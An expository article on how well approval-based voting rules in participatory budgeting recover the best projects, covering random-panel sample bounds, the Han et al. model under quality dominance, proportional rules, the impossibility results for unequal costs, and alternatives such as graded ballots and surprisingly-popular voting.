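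(m/ε²) · log(1/ε).

This formula doesn't depend on population size, so a city doesn't need a larger panel than a small town. If the panel finds only an approximately optimal budget for its own members, the guarantee weakens by a corresponding amount.

The proof covers the space of possible budgets with a grid of about (1/ε)^m points. At any one point, a random panel's average dissatisfaction is probably close to the population's, by an inequality like Hoeffding's. Making this true at all the points at once requires a panel size proportional to the logarithm of their number, which is where m · log(1/ε) comes from. Dissatisfaction changes gradually from one budget to the next, so the averages are also close between grid points. A budget that is best for the panel is therefore nearly best for the whole population.

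Brustle and colleagues also prove that some populations require a panel of at least the order of m/ε² members, so the upper bound can be improved by at most the logarithmic factor. In these populations, the projects come in pairs, and each resident cares about only one project. One project in each pair has very slightly more supporters than the other. To choose well, the panel has to identify the more popular project in most pairs. Each pair requires about 1/ε² observations, and a random panel member provides information about only one pair.

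These formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't give a panel size for a particular town. Hoeffding's inequality does give one for a ballot of 20 projects, each of which the town funds in full or not at all. There are about a million possible sets of projects, and a panel of 3,511 people is enough to come within 0.1 of the optimum with 95% probability, whatever the residents' preferences. That is about a third of the number who voted in Cambridge's last cycle, and 35 times the size of the Irish assembly. A smaller panel may do well if preferences are distributed more favorably, but this calculation doesn't guarantee it.

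No panel size can guarantee that average dissatisfaction stays within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible value. The best budget might satisfy everyone completely, but a panel that happens to include nobody from a small minority might choose one that leaves the minority dissatisfied. The lowest possible value is then zero, so even a tiny average dissatisfaction exceeds any fixed multiple of it.

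The theorem assumes that every panel member knows exactly how satisfied they would be with each budget, so the only source of error is the random choice of members. That error would disappear if the whole town sat on the panel. In a jury theorem, even a vote of the whole town can go wrong, because residents have only noisy signals of how good the projects are. If everyone overestimates the same project, a larger random panel will match the town's mistaken judgment more closely.

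## Choosing several projects of equal cost

Suppose a city has eight equally expensive projects on the ballot and money for four. Everyone wants the four that will turn out best. This is the simplest case of the budget model that Han, Ivaniuk, Elkind and Xia published in January 2026.

### The model

Han and colleagues give each project a quality, a whole number from 0 up to some maximum. Residents know beforehand how likely each quality is, but not which one is true. Each resident receives one signal about each project, positive or negative. The information structure lists the probability of a positive signal for every project at every quality level. In their example, there are three projects, and each can be good (quality 1) or bad (quality 0).

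| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive signal if good | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Positive signal if bad | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Given the qualities, all signals are independent across residents and projects. Under informative voting, residents approve exactly the projects about which they have positive signals, so the table also gives the approval rates. A voting rule takes the ballots, the costs and the budget B, and returns a set of projects that costs no more than B.

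The three projects cost 4, 3 and 2, and the budget is 7. Suppose the first two are good and the third is bad. Funding the first two then gives a welfare of 2 if welfare is the sum of the qualities, and 4 + 3 = 7 if each quality is multiplied by the project's cost. Funding the first and third gives 1 or 4. A rule that picks the first pair 90% of the time and the second pair otherwise achieves 95% of the best possible welfare by the first measure and about 96% by the second. Performance is the lowest such ratio over all combinations of qualities:

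performance = minimum over qualities of (expected welfare of the chosen set / welfare of the best affordable set).

A rule that does well for most combinations but badly for one has low performance, however unlikely that combination is. When every project costs one unit, the budget B is the number of projects the city can fund. The two measures of welfare then agree, and the best set is the B highest-quality projects.

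Earlier work on choosing several options looked for the set most likely to be right given the votes. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, started from EteRNA, an online game in which thousands of players propose and vote on designs for RNA molecules. A laboratory can test only a few designs, and the tests reveal which of them is best, so it is enough for the chosen set to include one excellent design. Other tasks call for exactly the k best options, or for the k best in the right order. Finding the most likely answer is NP-hard for all three aims. But if voters' rankings are noisy enough, choosing the k options with the highest Borda scores is optimal for the first two aims, which extends Young's result about a single winner.

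*Multi-winner Approval Voting Goes Epistemic* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2022) models approval ballots in which some options are true winners, and voter i approves each of these with probability p_i and each other option with probability q_i. If ten voters all have p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, and each option has an even chance of being a winner before the vote, an option with six or more approvals is probably a winner. When voters differ, the more reliable ones should get more weight, as in the two-option case. In a quiz, 76 people looked at 15 photographs of football matches and marked which of five teams they could see. An algorithm that estimated each person's reliability from the ballots alone identified the teams more accurately than a majority vote on each team.

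Allouche and colleagues let voters differ in reliability but assume that all true winners are equally easy to recognise, whereas Han and colleagues assume that voters are equally perceptive but that the quality of some projects is easier to judge.

### The voting rules

Several of the rules that Han and colleagues test come from research on fairness between voters who want different things. Suppose a city can fund three projects. Two-thirds of voters approve the same three, and the other third approve only a fourth. Choosing the projects with the most approvals would fund the larger group's three, while a *proportional* rule would fund two of those and the smaller group's one.

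In *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, Lackner and Skowron (2020) illustrate such rules with an election that can also be read as a choice between projects. Twelve residents vote on seven projects, each costing one unit, and the city can fund four.

| Residents | Projects they approve |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, b |
| 3 | a, c |
| 2 | a, d |
| 1 | b, c, f |
| 1 | e |
| 1 | f |
| 1 | g |

*Greedy approval* goes through the projects from most to fewest approvals and funds each one that still fits the budget. Here a has eight approvals, b and c have four each, and d and f tie for the last place with two. Cities use this rule more than any other, according to Rey and Maly's *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023).

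*Approval per cost* does the same after dividing each project's approvals by its cost, so the two rules are identical when every project costs one unit. If project *a* cost five units instead of one, its score would drop from 8 to 1.6 and it would fall from first place to fifth.

*Proportional approval voting*, which the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed in the late 19th century, scores whole sets of projects. Each resident adds 1 to a set's score for the first project in it that they approve, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on. The set with the highest score wins. In the example, this settles the tie in favour of f. Adding d would give two residents a second project, which raises the score by 1. Adding f would raise it by 1⅓, because one resident gets a first project and the resident who approves b, c and f gets a third.

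*Greedy cover* picks the project with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approved it, and repeats with the remaining residents. After it picks a, four residents remain. Two of them approve f, and e and g then have one supporter each, so the rule funds a, f, e and g.

*Phragmén's rule* gives every resident imaginary money at the same steady rate. As soon as a project's approvers together have enough to pay for it, the rule funds the project and resets their balances to zero. The eight supporters of project a can pay for it at time 0.125. Projects b and c follow, in either order, at 0.344 and 0.430, and then d at 0.625, ahead of f at 0.715.

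The *method of equal shares* divides the budget equally among residents and gives them all their imaginary money at the start. Each round funds the project with the lowest price per approver, and its approvers split the cost as evenly as they can. In the example, everyone starts with 4/12, or 0.333. The supporters of a pay 0.125 each, which leaves them with 0.208. The four supporters of b then have 0.958 between them, just short of its cost, and the same is true of c. The rule therefore stops after one project and leaves three-quarters of the budget unspent.

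Such shortfalls are common. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports that in real elections Equal Shares spends only 45% of the budget on average. Cities usually add a second stage to spend the rest. Han and colleagues test greedy approval and Phragmén's rule for this stage. Another approach is to raise everyone's starting share in small steps and rerun Equal Shares after each one. In the example, raising the share from 0.333 to 0.344 would be enough to fund b.

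| Rule | Projects funded |
|---|---|
| Greedy approval | a, b, c and either d or f |
| Proportional approval voting | a, b, c, f |
| Greedy cover | a, e, f, g |
| Phragmén's rule | a, b, c, d |
| Equal shares alone | a |
| Equal shares, then greedy approval | a, b, c and either d or f |

Greedy cover funds two projects that only one resident in twelve supports. That may be reasonable if residents want different things, but it looks like a mistake if they all want the best projects and their approvals are evidence of quality.

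### The theorem for unit costs

Han and colleagues prove that these differences no longer affect welfare when the electorate is large enough. They assume unit costs, informative voting and quality dominance. Quality dominance means that a higher-quality project always has a higher approval rate than a lower-quality one. The three projects in their example satisfy this condition because the lowest approval rate for a good project is 0.60 and the highest for a bad one is 0.40. Under these assumptions, performance tends to 1 as the number of voters grows for greedy approval, proportional approval voting, greedy cover, Phragmén's rule, and equal shares with either second stage.

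For greedy approval the proof takes a few lines. Choose any two projects of different quality. For each resident, let X be 1 if they approve only the better project, −1 if they approve only the worse one, and 0 if they approve both or neither. The expected value of X is the gap between the two approval rates. Let D be the smallest such gap between any two projects of different quality. The worse project can match the better one only if the sum of X over all n residents is zero or less, and by Hoeffding's inequality this has probability at most exp(−nD²/2). With m projects there are fewer than m² pairs, so

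probability of missing the best set ≤ m² · exp(−nD²/2).

Performance is at least 1 minus this probability. For eight projects, the bound gives the following limits.

| Number of voters | D = 0.1 | D = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | no guarantee | 0.43 |
| 500 | no guarantee | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | below 0.000001 |
| 2,000 | 0.003 | below 0.000001 |

For 99% certainty, 1,753 voters are enough if D is 0.1, and 439 if D is 0.2. These figures are based on all m² = 64 pairs of projects, but fewer pairs matter if one set of four is clearly the best. The group can then make a mistake only if one of the four projects outside the set gets at least as many approvals as one of the four inside. That leaves 16 pairs and lowers the figures to 1,476 and 369. The numbers actually needed are smaller still. A normal approximation gives about 500 voters if the four good projects have an approval rate of 0.55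 and the four bad ones 0.45, and about 120 if the rates are 0.60 and 0.40.

Near-ties do little harm when approval rates track value closely, but quality dominance doesn't guarantee this. It requires only that better projects be more popular, by any amount, so a good project might have an approval rate of 0.501 and a useless one 0.500. The theorem still holds, but with D = 0.001 the bound requires 17.5 million voters.

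The theorem does not cover equal shares without a second stage because, in a large electorate, that method always stops at least one project short of what the city can afford. Suppose the city can afford four projects and residents have bought three, which leaves them one unit of money in total, the cost of one project. If 77% of them approve a fourth project, those supporters hold only about 0.77 units, because approval is unrelated to how much money a resident has left. They therefore cannot buy it. If exactly four projects are good and the rest are worthless, the method can achieve at most three-quarters of the possible welfare.

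### Why proportional rules also find the best projects

After choosing the first project, greedy cover counts only the approvals of residents who did not approve that project. Phragmén's rule and equal shares give more influence to residents who have spent little so far. The residents these rules favor may not be good judges of the remaining projects.

In this model, a resident's signals about different projects are independent, so residents who approved the first project funded and those who didn't approve the other projects at about the same rates. Suppose 1,000 residents vote, the first project has an approval rate of 0.6, and a second and third have rates of 0.5 and 0.4. Of the roughly 600 residents who approved the first project, about 300 approve the second and 240 the third. Of the other 400, about 200 approve the second and 160 the third. Both groups favor the second project, so it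 beats the third however the rule weights the groups. The same holds when the rule has already funded several projects and residents are divided into many groups by which of those projects they approved. With enough voters, even the smallest group is large enough for its approval rates to be close to their expected values.

Proportional approval voting never removes anyone, but the argument is similar. If two projects have approval rates p and q, a resident's expected contribution to the score of that pair is

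p + q − pq/2.

A small increase in q raises the expected score by 1 − p/2 times that increase, and this factor is always positive. Replacing a project with a more popular one therefore always raises the expected score, and the same is true of larger sets. With enough voters, the best set also gets the highest actual score.

These arguments do not require signals to be independent across projects. Some residents might be generous and approve almost everything, which makes their signals correlated across projects. The arguments still hold if every group of residents, generous or strict, favours better projects and ranks the remaining projects in the same order.

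If they don't, a proportional rule can fail no matter how many people vote. Suppose the city can fund two of three projects. A and B are good, and engineers explained both at the same public meeting. C is worthless, but it impressed people who missed the meeting.

| Share of residents | Projects they approve |
|---|---|
| 55% | A, B |
| 5% | A, C |
| 40% | C |

The approval rates of A, B and C are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45, so quality dominance holds, and greedy approval correctly funds A and B. But every resident who did not approve A approved C, so greedy cover, Phragmén's rule and proportional approval voting all fund A and C, and achieve half the possible welfare. Equal shares funds only A, and a second stage of greedy approval then adds B. This result is correct because C's supporters have too little money to fund it, which would not always be true with a larger budget.

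Greedy approval avoids this problem because its proof uses total approvals and allows the marks on one ballot to depend on each other in any way. This is useful in practice because such dependence is hard to avoid. For example, Cambridge limits each voter to five projects, so a mark for one project leaves less room for the others. Proportional rules, however, are meant for electorates whose members have different interests, and there the minority's support for C might be a good reason to fund it. Nobody can tell from the ballots alone whether C's supporters have different needs or worse information.

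### Simulations

Han and colleagues also simulated elections with eight projects and enough money to fund four. Each project's quality was 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. They divided the range of approval rates from 0.1 to 0.9 into three equal bands, one for each quality level, and drew each project's rate at random from the band for its quality. (For elections with unequal costs, they also drew each project's cost at random between 1 and the chosen cost ratio.) For each number of voters, they generated 100 sets of projects and ran 100 votes on each, then averaged the ratio of the welfare achieved to the highest possible welfare.

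With unit costs, most of the rules score very close to 1 with only 20 voters. The bound requires far more voters, partly because the signals in the simulations are strong. Typical approval rates are about 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77 for the three quality levels. With 20 voters, a project at 0.50 overtakes one at 0.77 only about 3% of the time, and a project at 0.23 almost never does. A rule can also score well without choosing the best set. If that set has a total quality of 8 and the rule swaps one project of quality 2 for one of quality 1, it still achieves 87.5% of the possible welfare. Finally, the simulations measure average performance, whereas the theorem concerns the worst case.

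Greedy cover needs about 3,000 voters to reach 0.99 because it discards evidence quickly when good projects are popular. If the first three winners each have an approval rate of 0.77, only about 1.3% of voters approve none of them. That leaves one or two people out of 100, or about 38 out of 3,000, to choose the fourth project. The theorem is true of greedy cover, but it would be of little use to a town with a few hundred voters.

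Equal shares alone also stays well below 1, because it leaves money unspent. Adding either second stage removes the loss.

These results suggest that a city whose projects all cost the same can choose among most of the rules based on fairness without losing much accuracy. But the simulations draw approval rates from separate bands, so quality dominance holds in every election, and they treat signals as independent across projects. They therefore show how quickly the theorem takes effect when its assumptions hold, but not whether real projects meet those assumptions.

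### When popularity does not follow quality

Han and colleagues call quality dominance a mild assumption, on the grounds that quality is often easy to recognize, but it combines two claims. The weaker claim is that any given project would attract more approvals if it were better, and the much stronger one is that a good project attracts more approvals than a worse project of a completely different kind.

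Suppose the city can fund either new drainage pipes, which few people think about, or a splash park, which looks delightful in a drawing.

| | Drainage pipes | Splash park |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate if good | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Approval rate if bad | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Residents have useful evidence about both projects, since each is 25 percentage points more popular if it is good. But if the pipes are good and the park is bad, the park's expected approval is still higher, at 55% to 45%. With ten voters, the pipes win by chance about a third of the time. With 100 voters they win about 8% of the time, and with 1,000 almost never. Performance under greedy approval therefore tends to 0 as turnout grows.

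A city that knew the table could work out the right answer from the votes, because the pipes have the level of support expected of good pipes and the park has the level expected of a bad park. To make this comparison, the city would need to know how popular each kind of project usually is when it succeeds and when it fails, perhaps from the record of earlier budgets. None of the rules above adjusts for these differences, because they all count an approval for one project the same as an approval for any other of the same cost.

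Quality dominance also becomes more demanding as the quality scale becomes finer. The approval rates for each quality level must lie in a band that doesn't overlap with the others, and all the bands must fit between 0 and 1. Equally good projects can differ a lot in popularity when there are two levels, but with ten levels the bands can be at most 0.1 wide on average. If quality varied continuously, almost any lasting difference in popularity between equally good projects would break the condition. The assumption may well be mild when projects either work or fail, but it is severe when their quality varies by degrees.

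Publicity can break quality dominance even between projects of the same kind. Procaccia and colleagues describe how EteRNA designs that get votes early become more visible and so collect more votes. The final count then depends partly on which designs players happened to see first. This feedback also violates the assumption that voters' signals are independent.

A secret ballot would prevent that snowball but not a misleading campaign before the vote. Suppose two playgrounds each have an approval rate of 0.60 if good and 0.40 if bad, and only the first is good. Supporters of the second send every household a leaflet that leaves out the playground's safety problems. If the leaflet persuades half of the people who would not otherwise have approved it, that playground's approval rate rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and a large electorate will almost surely fund the worse playground. If the leaflet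 persuades only one-third of them, the playgrounds tie at 0.60, and the ballots look exactly as they would if both were good. Unlike in the case of the pipes and the splash park, it would not help to know how popular good and bad playgrounds usually are. The city would have to find out about the leaflet or inspect the plans.

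## Why unequal costs break the guarantee

When every project costs the same, a city can rank the projects by quality and fund as many as it can afford, starting from the top. Under quality dominance, a large electorate supplies that ranking. When costs differ, a ranking isn't enough. Suppose a city with $500,000 can either renovate a swimming pool for $500,000 or build five bus shelters for $100,000 each, and everyone knows that the pool is better than any one shelter. If the pool has quality 3 and each shelter has quality 1, the shelters are the better choice, with a total quality of 5. If each shelter has quality 0 instead, the pool is the better choice, even though the ranking is the same.

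The city needs to know how much better the pool is, and approval rates don't show this. Even under quality dominance, a 20-percentage-point gap in approval can accompany a large difference in quality, a small one or none.

### Two worlds with the same votes

Han and colleagues use this gap in the evidence to prove that, if costs can differ without limit, no voting rule can guarantee much more than half of the best possible welfare. In their example, the ballot has m projects and the budget is m. One large project costs the whole budget and the other m − 1 cost 1 each, so the city can fund either the large project or all the small ones. Each project is good (quality 1) or bad (quality 0), and welfare is the number of good projects funded. The proof compares two possible worlds.

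| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate of the large project | 0.6 if good, 0.4 if bad | 0.6 if good, 0.3 if bad |
| Approval rate of each small project | 0.6 if good, 0.4 if bad | 0.4 if good, 0.2 if bad |
| What is true | Only the large project is good | Every project is good |
| Welfare from the large project | 1 | 1 |
| Welfare from all the small projects | 0 | m − 1 |

Quality dominance holds in both worlds because every good project has a higher approval rate than every bad one. In world A, the rates are 0.6 for good projects and 0.4 for bad ones. In world B, they are at least 0.4 for good projects and at most 0.3 for bad ones.

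In both worlds, the large project has an approval rate of 0.6 and each small one a rate of 0.4. Any particular set of ballots is therefore as likely in one world as in the other, so a rule must fund the large project with the same probability, x, in both. Adding voters would only make the estimates of these same two rates more precise.

In world A, the rule achieves a share x of the best possible welfare. In world B, it achieves

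[x + (m − 1)(1 − x)] / (m − 1) = 1 − x · (m − 2)/(m − 1).

Raising x helps in world A and hurts in world B. The best compromise makes the two shares equal, which happens when

x = (m − 1)/(2m − 3).

This value of x is also the highest performance any rule can guarantee across the two worlds. It is 0.667 with three projects, 0.571 with five and 0.503 with 101, and approaches one half as m grows.

Familiar rules do much worse than the compromise because, in a large electorate, they almost always make the same choice in both worlds. Greedy approval funds the large project, which achieves only 1/(m − 1) of the possible welfare in world B. Approval per cost funds the small projects, which achieve nothing in world A. A project with 40% approval is worthless in world A, but dividing approvals by cost treats it as two-thirds as good as one with 60%. That would make sense if approval rates were proportional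 to quality.

### Bounds by cost ratio

In that example the cost ratio α grows with the number of projects. Han and colleagues adapt it to a fixed cost ratio. If welfare is the sum of the qualities, no rule can guarantee more than

(⌈α⌉ − 1)/(2⌈α⌉ − 3),

where ⌈α⌉ is α rounded up to a whole number. If each quality counts in proportion to the project's cost, the ceiling is α/(2α − 1). The example for cost-weighted quality has only two projects and a budget of α. The more popular one costs 1 and is good in both worlds. The other costs α and is good in only one of them. Here the danger is that a small project uses up money that a large one needs.

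Under quality dominance, greedy approval also has a lower bound of 1/⌈α⌉ on its performance in a large electorate, by either measure. The proof for summed quality starts from the fact that greedy approval almost surely picks the best project that still fits at each step. When nothing more fits, it has funded at least 1/⌈α⌉ as many projects as any other affordable set. Each funded project can therefore be matched with at most ⌈α⌉ projects in the best set, none of higher quality than the funded one.

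| Cost ratio α | Ceiling for any rule, summed quality | Ceiling for any rule, cost-weighted quality | Floor for greedy approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.571 | 0.556 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.529 | 0.526 | 0.100 |
| 55 (Cambridge) | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.018 |

At α = 5, the best guarantee for summed quality lies between 0.2 and 0.571. Han and colleagues leave the search for rules with stronger guarantees to future work.

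The floor for greedy approval can't be raised, because in some cases the rule does no better. Suppose the budget is 5, and the ballot has one project of cost 5 and quality 2 and five projects of cost 1 and quality 1. The expensive project is better than any of the others, so under quality dominance a large electorate gives it the most approvals. Greedy approval spends the whole budget on it, for a total quality of 2. Funding the five cheaper projects would have given 5, so the result is 40% of the best possible. If the expensive project also had quality 1 but still got the most approvals, the result would be 20%, which is the floor. Quality dominance allows this because it doesn't restrict the order of equally good projects.

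By the cost-weighted measure, greedy approval chose correctly in the first case, since the large project is worth 10 and the five small ones are worth 5 in total. But greedy approval can also do badly by this measure, because if it first funds a popular project that costs 1, the remaining 4 is too little for an equally good project that costs 5. The city again gets a fifth of what it could have had.

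For summed quality, the ceiling equals 1 whenever α is above 1 and no more than 2, so it rules nothing out, but only because Han and colleagues' example then has a single small project. A slightly different example gives a lower ceiling. Suppose the budget is $200,000, the large project costs $101,000 and two small projects cost $100,000 each. Funding the large project leaves $99,000, too little for either small project. With the approval rates of the two worlds, the best compromise funds the large project with probability 2/3 and guarantees 2/3 of the possible welfare. The result for cost-weighted quality is almost the same. A 1% difference in cost can thus lower the best possible guarantee from 1 to about 0.67.

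That loss arises because the city can afford only two projects. If it could afford 20 projects of nearly equal cost, greedy approval would lose at most about one place in 20.

### When a larger budget helps

In all the examples so far, one project costs at least half the budget. Whether a larger budget would help depends on how the city measures welfare.

Suppose a city funds projects in order of value per dollar and stops at the first one that doesn't fit. None of the remaining projects offers more value per dollar than those already funded. If the city has spent a share s of its budget, it has therefore achieved at least a share s of the best possible welfare.

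Under the cost-weighted measure, a project's value per dollar equals its quality. In a large electorate, greedy approval considers projects in order of quality, and it does well when each project is small compared with the budget. In Cambridge's March 2026 vote, the eight most popular projects used 78.2% of the $1 million, and the next project, the basketball courts, cost more than what was left. If the vote met the model's assumptions, those eight alone achieved at least 78.2% of the best possible cost-weighted quality, while the guarantee based on the cost ratio is only 1.8%.

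Under the summed measure, a project's value per dollar is its quality divided by its cost, and the city can't rank projects this way from approval rates alone. Suppose there are ten projects of cost 5, fifty projects of cost 1 and a budget of 50, with the approval rates of worlds A and B. If the city spends a share x of its budget on the large projects, it achieves a share x of the best possible total quality in world A and at most 1 − 0.8x in world B. The best guarantee is therefore 5/9, or 0.556, and multiplying the budget and the number of projects of each type by the same factor doesn't change it. A larger budget can't make up for the missing information under summed quality, whereas under cost-weighted quality the worst losses come from large projects that don't fit in the budget.

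### What a better-informed planner could do

A voting rule in this theorem uses the ballots, the costs and the budget, but not the information structure. A planner who had that table could tell the two worlds apart. A small project with 40% approval is bad under world A's table and good under world B's. A city with such a table could likewise choose correctly between the drainage pipes and the splash park.

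The same method works for any number of projects. For each one, the planner looks up the approval rates at the different quality levels and picks the level whose rate is closest to the actual share of approvals. Let d be the smallest gap between two rates for the same project. The planner can misjudge a project only if its share of approvals is off by at least d/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, with m projects and n voters,

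probability of misjudging any project ≤ 2m · exp(−nd²/2).

For 20 projects and a gap of 0.1, 1,659 voters are enough for 99% certainty. Once the planner knows the qualities, it still has to solve the *knapsack problem*, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. With 20 projects, a computer can check all of the roughly one million sets. Performance therefore tends to 1 at any cost ratio.

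This requires only that each project's approval rate differ from one quality level to the next, which is a weaker condition than quality dominance. The table doesn't have to be exact. If the rates are 0.2 apart, a planner with enough votes can tolerate errors of almost 0.1 in each figure.

Han and colleagues attribute their negative result to the "multi-project structure and budget constraints" of participatory budgeting. Those features matter, but the obstacle disappears once the planner knows what a given approval rate implies about quality. In practice, a city would need some way to learn this.

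### Asking voters for more than approval

Voters could be asked to judge value per dollar directly. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024) describes a ballot on the Stanford Participatory Budgeting platform that lets voters rank a few projects by value for money. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) recommends value-for-money comparisons for long ballots because they take little effort. If projects with better value per dollar always had more support, the argument about larger budgets would apply to summed quality too. But voters would have to weigh costs and benefits together, and the most popular projects might still not be the best value.

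Voters can also grade the options. According to Ville de Paris' *Le Jugement majoritaire, qu'est-ce que c'est ?* (2021), voters in the city's participatory budget gave each project one of four grades, from "I love it" to "I'm not convinced". The city ranked projects by their median grade and broke ties by the share of higher grades. Grades provide more information than approvals, but the city used them only to rank the projects. A ranking was also enough to decide the citywide vote in 2025, when the city promised to fund the best-liked projects up to a limit of €6 million, according to Ville de Paris' *Budget participatif* (2025).

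Grades could be more useful if the median grade were correct. Morreau (2020), in *Democracy without Enlightenment*, proves a jury theorem showing that the median is likely to be correct in a large electorate of independent voters if fewer than half grade a project too high and fewer than half grade it too low. Few voters need to be exactly right. For example, if 46% grade too low, 44% too high and 10% correctly, the median is correct. But if 55% grade too high, the median is too high however many people vote.

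Even if the grades are correct, a city must give each grade a number before it can compare the total value of three projects graded "I love it" with that of one graded "why not?". Many projects may also get the same grade. *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) describes a peer assessment in which most projects had a median of "Outstanding" or "Very Good", so medians alone couldn't rank them.

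Numerical estimates avoid the problem of scale when there is something to measure. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) describes how the statistician Francis Galton asked about 800 visitors to a country fair to guess the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, 0.75% above the true weight of 1,198. Residents could similarly estimate how many homes a storm drain would protect from flooding. But to compare the drain with a dog park, the city would need to decide how many protected homes the park is worth.

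On a *threshold approval* ballot, voters approve every project worth at least a stated amount to them. *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting* (Benade, Nath and colleagues, 2017) compared these ballots with knapsack votes, in which voters propose a set of projects that fits the budget, and with rankings by value and by value for money. Threshold approval was the best of the four in theory, and experiments with data from real budget votes supported that conclusion. However, voters in the paper's model know what each project is worth to them, and the task is to infer those values from limited ballots. If voters' evidence is unreliable, a project that 40% of them think is worth at least $100,000 may still be worthless.

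### Learning from earlier votes

A city could also compare the approval rates of past projects with how they turned out. Ville de Paris' *Budget Participatif 2023* (2023), for example, links to an open dataset on how the city carried out winning projects. But a completed project isn't necessarily a good one, and projects that lost the vote have no outcomes to record. A city that funds nine projects a year would also need many years of data to learn how approval rates relate to outcomes for each type of project, such as playgrounds or drains.

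Earlier ballots can help even without data on how the projects turned out. Suppose the better projects in past votes were more popular. If small projects had approval rates of about 0.6 or about 0.4, a rate of 0.4 indicates a bad project, as in world A. If they had rates of about 0.4 or 0.2, it indicates a good one, as in world B. This works only if past ballots included both good and bad projects of the same kind and residents still judge them in the same way.

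Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) proves in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* that if at least three voters make independent errors on a batch of yes-or-no questions, we can use their answers to narrow their accuracies to two possible sets without an answer key. Suppose three voters are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. The first two then agree on 62% of questions, the first and third on 56%, and the second and third on 54%. Only one other set of accuracies, 20%, 30% and 40%, produces the same agreement rates. To choose between the two sets, we have to assume that these voters are usually right.

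### Asking voters to predict the vote

The voters may already have information that the city lacks. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. On average, people predicted more yes votes than there were. The *surprisingly popular* method chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which here is no.

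Weighting votes by confidence would not have corrected the mistake, because both sides were about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues also construct two questions with opposite correct answers that produce the same votes and the same confidence, even from people who reason perfectly. On each question, two-thirds of people say yes. When the correct answer is no, everyone predicts that at least 71% will say yes, but when it is yes, nobody predicts more than 50%.

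Voters' predictions of the approval rate separate the two worlds of the budget problem in the same way. Suppose a small project has 40% approval. Voters know the approval rates in their own world and initially think the project is equally likely to be good or bad. In world A, a good small project gets 60% approval and a bad one gets 40%, so voters predict about 50% on average. In world B, the rates are 40% and 20%, so they predict about 30%. The project is therefore less popular than predicted in world A, where it is bad, and more popular than predicted in world B, where it is good.

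Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. In the art study, people knew that expensive works are rare, so a majority seldom judged any work expensive. The method corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed to classify a work as expensive from 50% to about 25%.

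This comparison only separates two possibilities, whereas projects may have several quality levels. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, use predictions to recover how people would respond in each possible case. In world A, a voter who approves the small project thinks it is 60% likely to be good and predicts 52% approval. A voter who doesn't approve it thinks it is 40% likely to be good and predicts 48%. Let a be the approval rate if the project is good and b the rate if it is bad. Then

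0.6a + 0.4b = 0.52 and 0.4a + 0.6b = 0.48,

which gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. Since the actual rate is 0.4, the project is bad. With more than two possibilities, the method asks voters how likely they think each one is, and some of them also predict the average answer. It needs at least as many of these predictions as there are possibilities.

Chen and colleagues' experiment gives only weak support. They asked 199 participants at a university in Singapore to judge which of four price ranges each of 20 digital artworks belonged to. The method was off by 1.25 ranges on average, compared with 1.50 for choosing the range that participants thought most likely. But it found the right range for only five of the 20 works, the number expected from random guessing. Someone who always chose the second-lowest range would have been off by 0.85. The participants probably knew too little about the prices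 for any method to do well.

Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) found in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* that, for long ballots, using even a little information about predictions improves on classical voting rules. But they aimed to recover a ranking, which is not enough when costs differ.

None of these tests involved a public budget. Residents would have to know how popular good and bad projects of each kind usually are. Prelec and colleagues warn that a voter could help a favourite option by dishonestly predicting low support for it. If a misleading leaflet has persuaded people without their realising it, their predictions won't correct for its effect.

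### Simulations with unequal costs

Han and colleagues' simulations suggest that typical losses are much smaller than the worst case. The simulations used only synthetic data and the same eight-project design as for equal costs, but with costs from 1 to 5 and a budget of 8. With between 10 and 100 voters, every rule scored above 0.57, the upper limit on what any rule can guarantee at this cost ratio, but none came close to 1.

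Equal shares completed by greedy approval did best. Approval per cost, Phragmén's rule and equal shares completed by Phragmén's rule came next, ahead of greedy approval and proportional approval voting. Equal shares may have done well because it favours projects with a low cost per approver, which tends to leave money for more projects. That can't be the whole explanation, because the results were similar for cost-weighted quality, where a low cost is no advantage in itself.

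Scores above 0.57 don't contradict the theorem, because they are averages rather than worst cases. The simulation's design also makes the problem easier. Typical approval rates rise in even steps with quality, so the simulated votes contain evidence of how much better one project is than another, which the votes in the two worlds lack. Real approval rates may be less informative.

Han and colleagues raised the budget from 5 to 30 at a cost ratio of 5. All the rules did better once the city could afford most of the options on the ballot, but small budgets affected the rules in quite different ways.

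Performance also tended to fall as the cost ratio rose. With the budget fixed at 7, greedy approval and proportional approval voting did worse each time the ratio increased, from 1 to 3, 5 and then 7. For the versions of equal shares, the difference in performance between ratios of 5 and 7 was not significant, and greedy cover did better at 5 than at 3. In this test, however, a higher cost ratio also made the projects more expensive on average. A budget of 7 pays for seven of the eight projects when each costs 1, but covers less than a quarter of their expected total cost at a ratio of 7.

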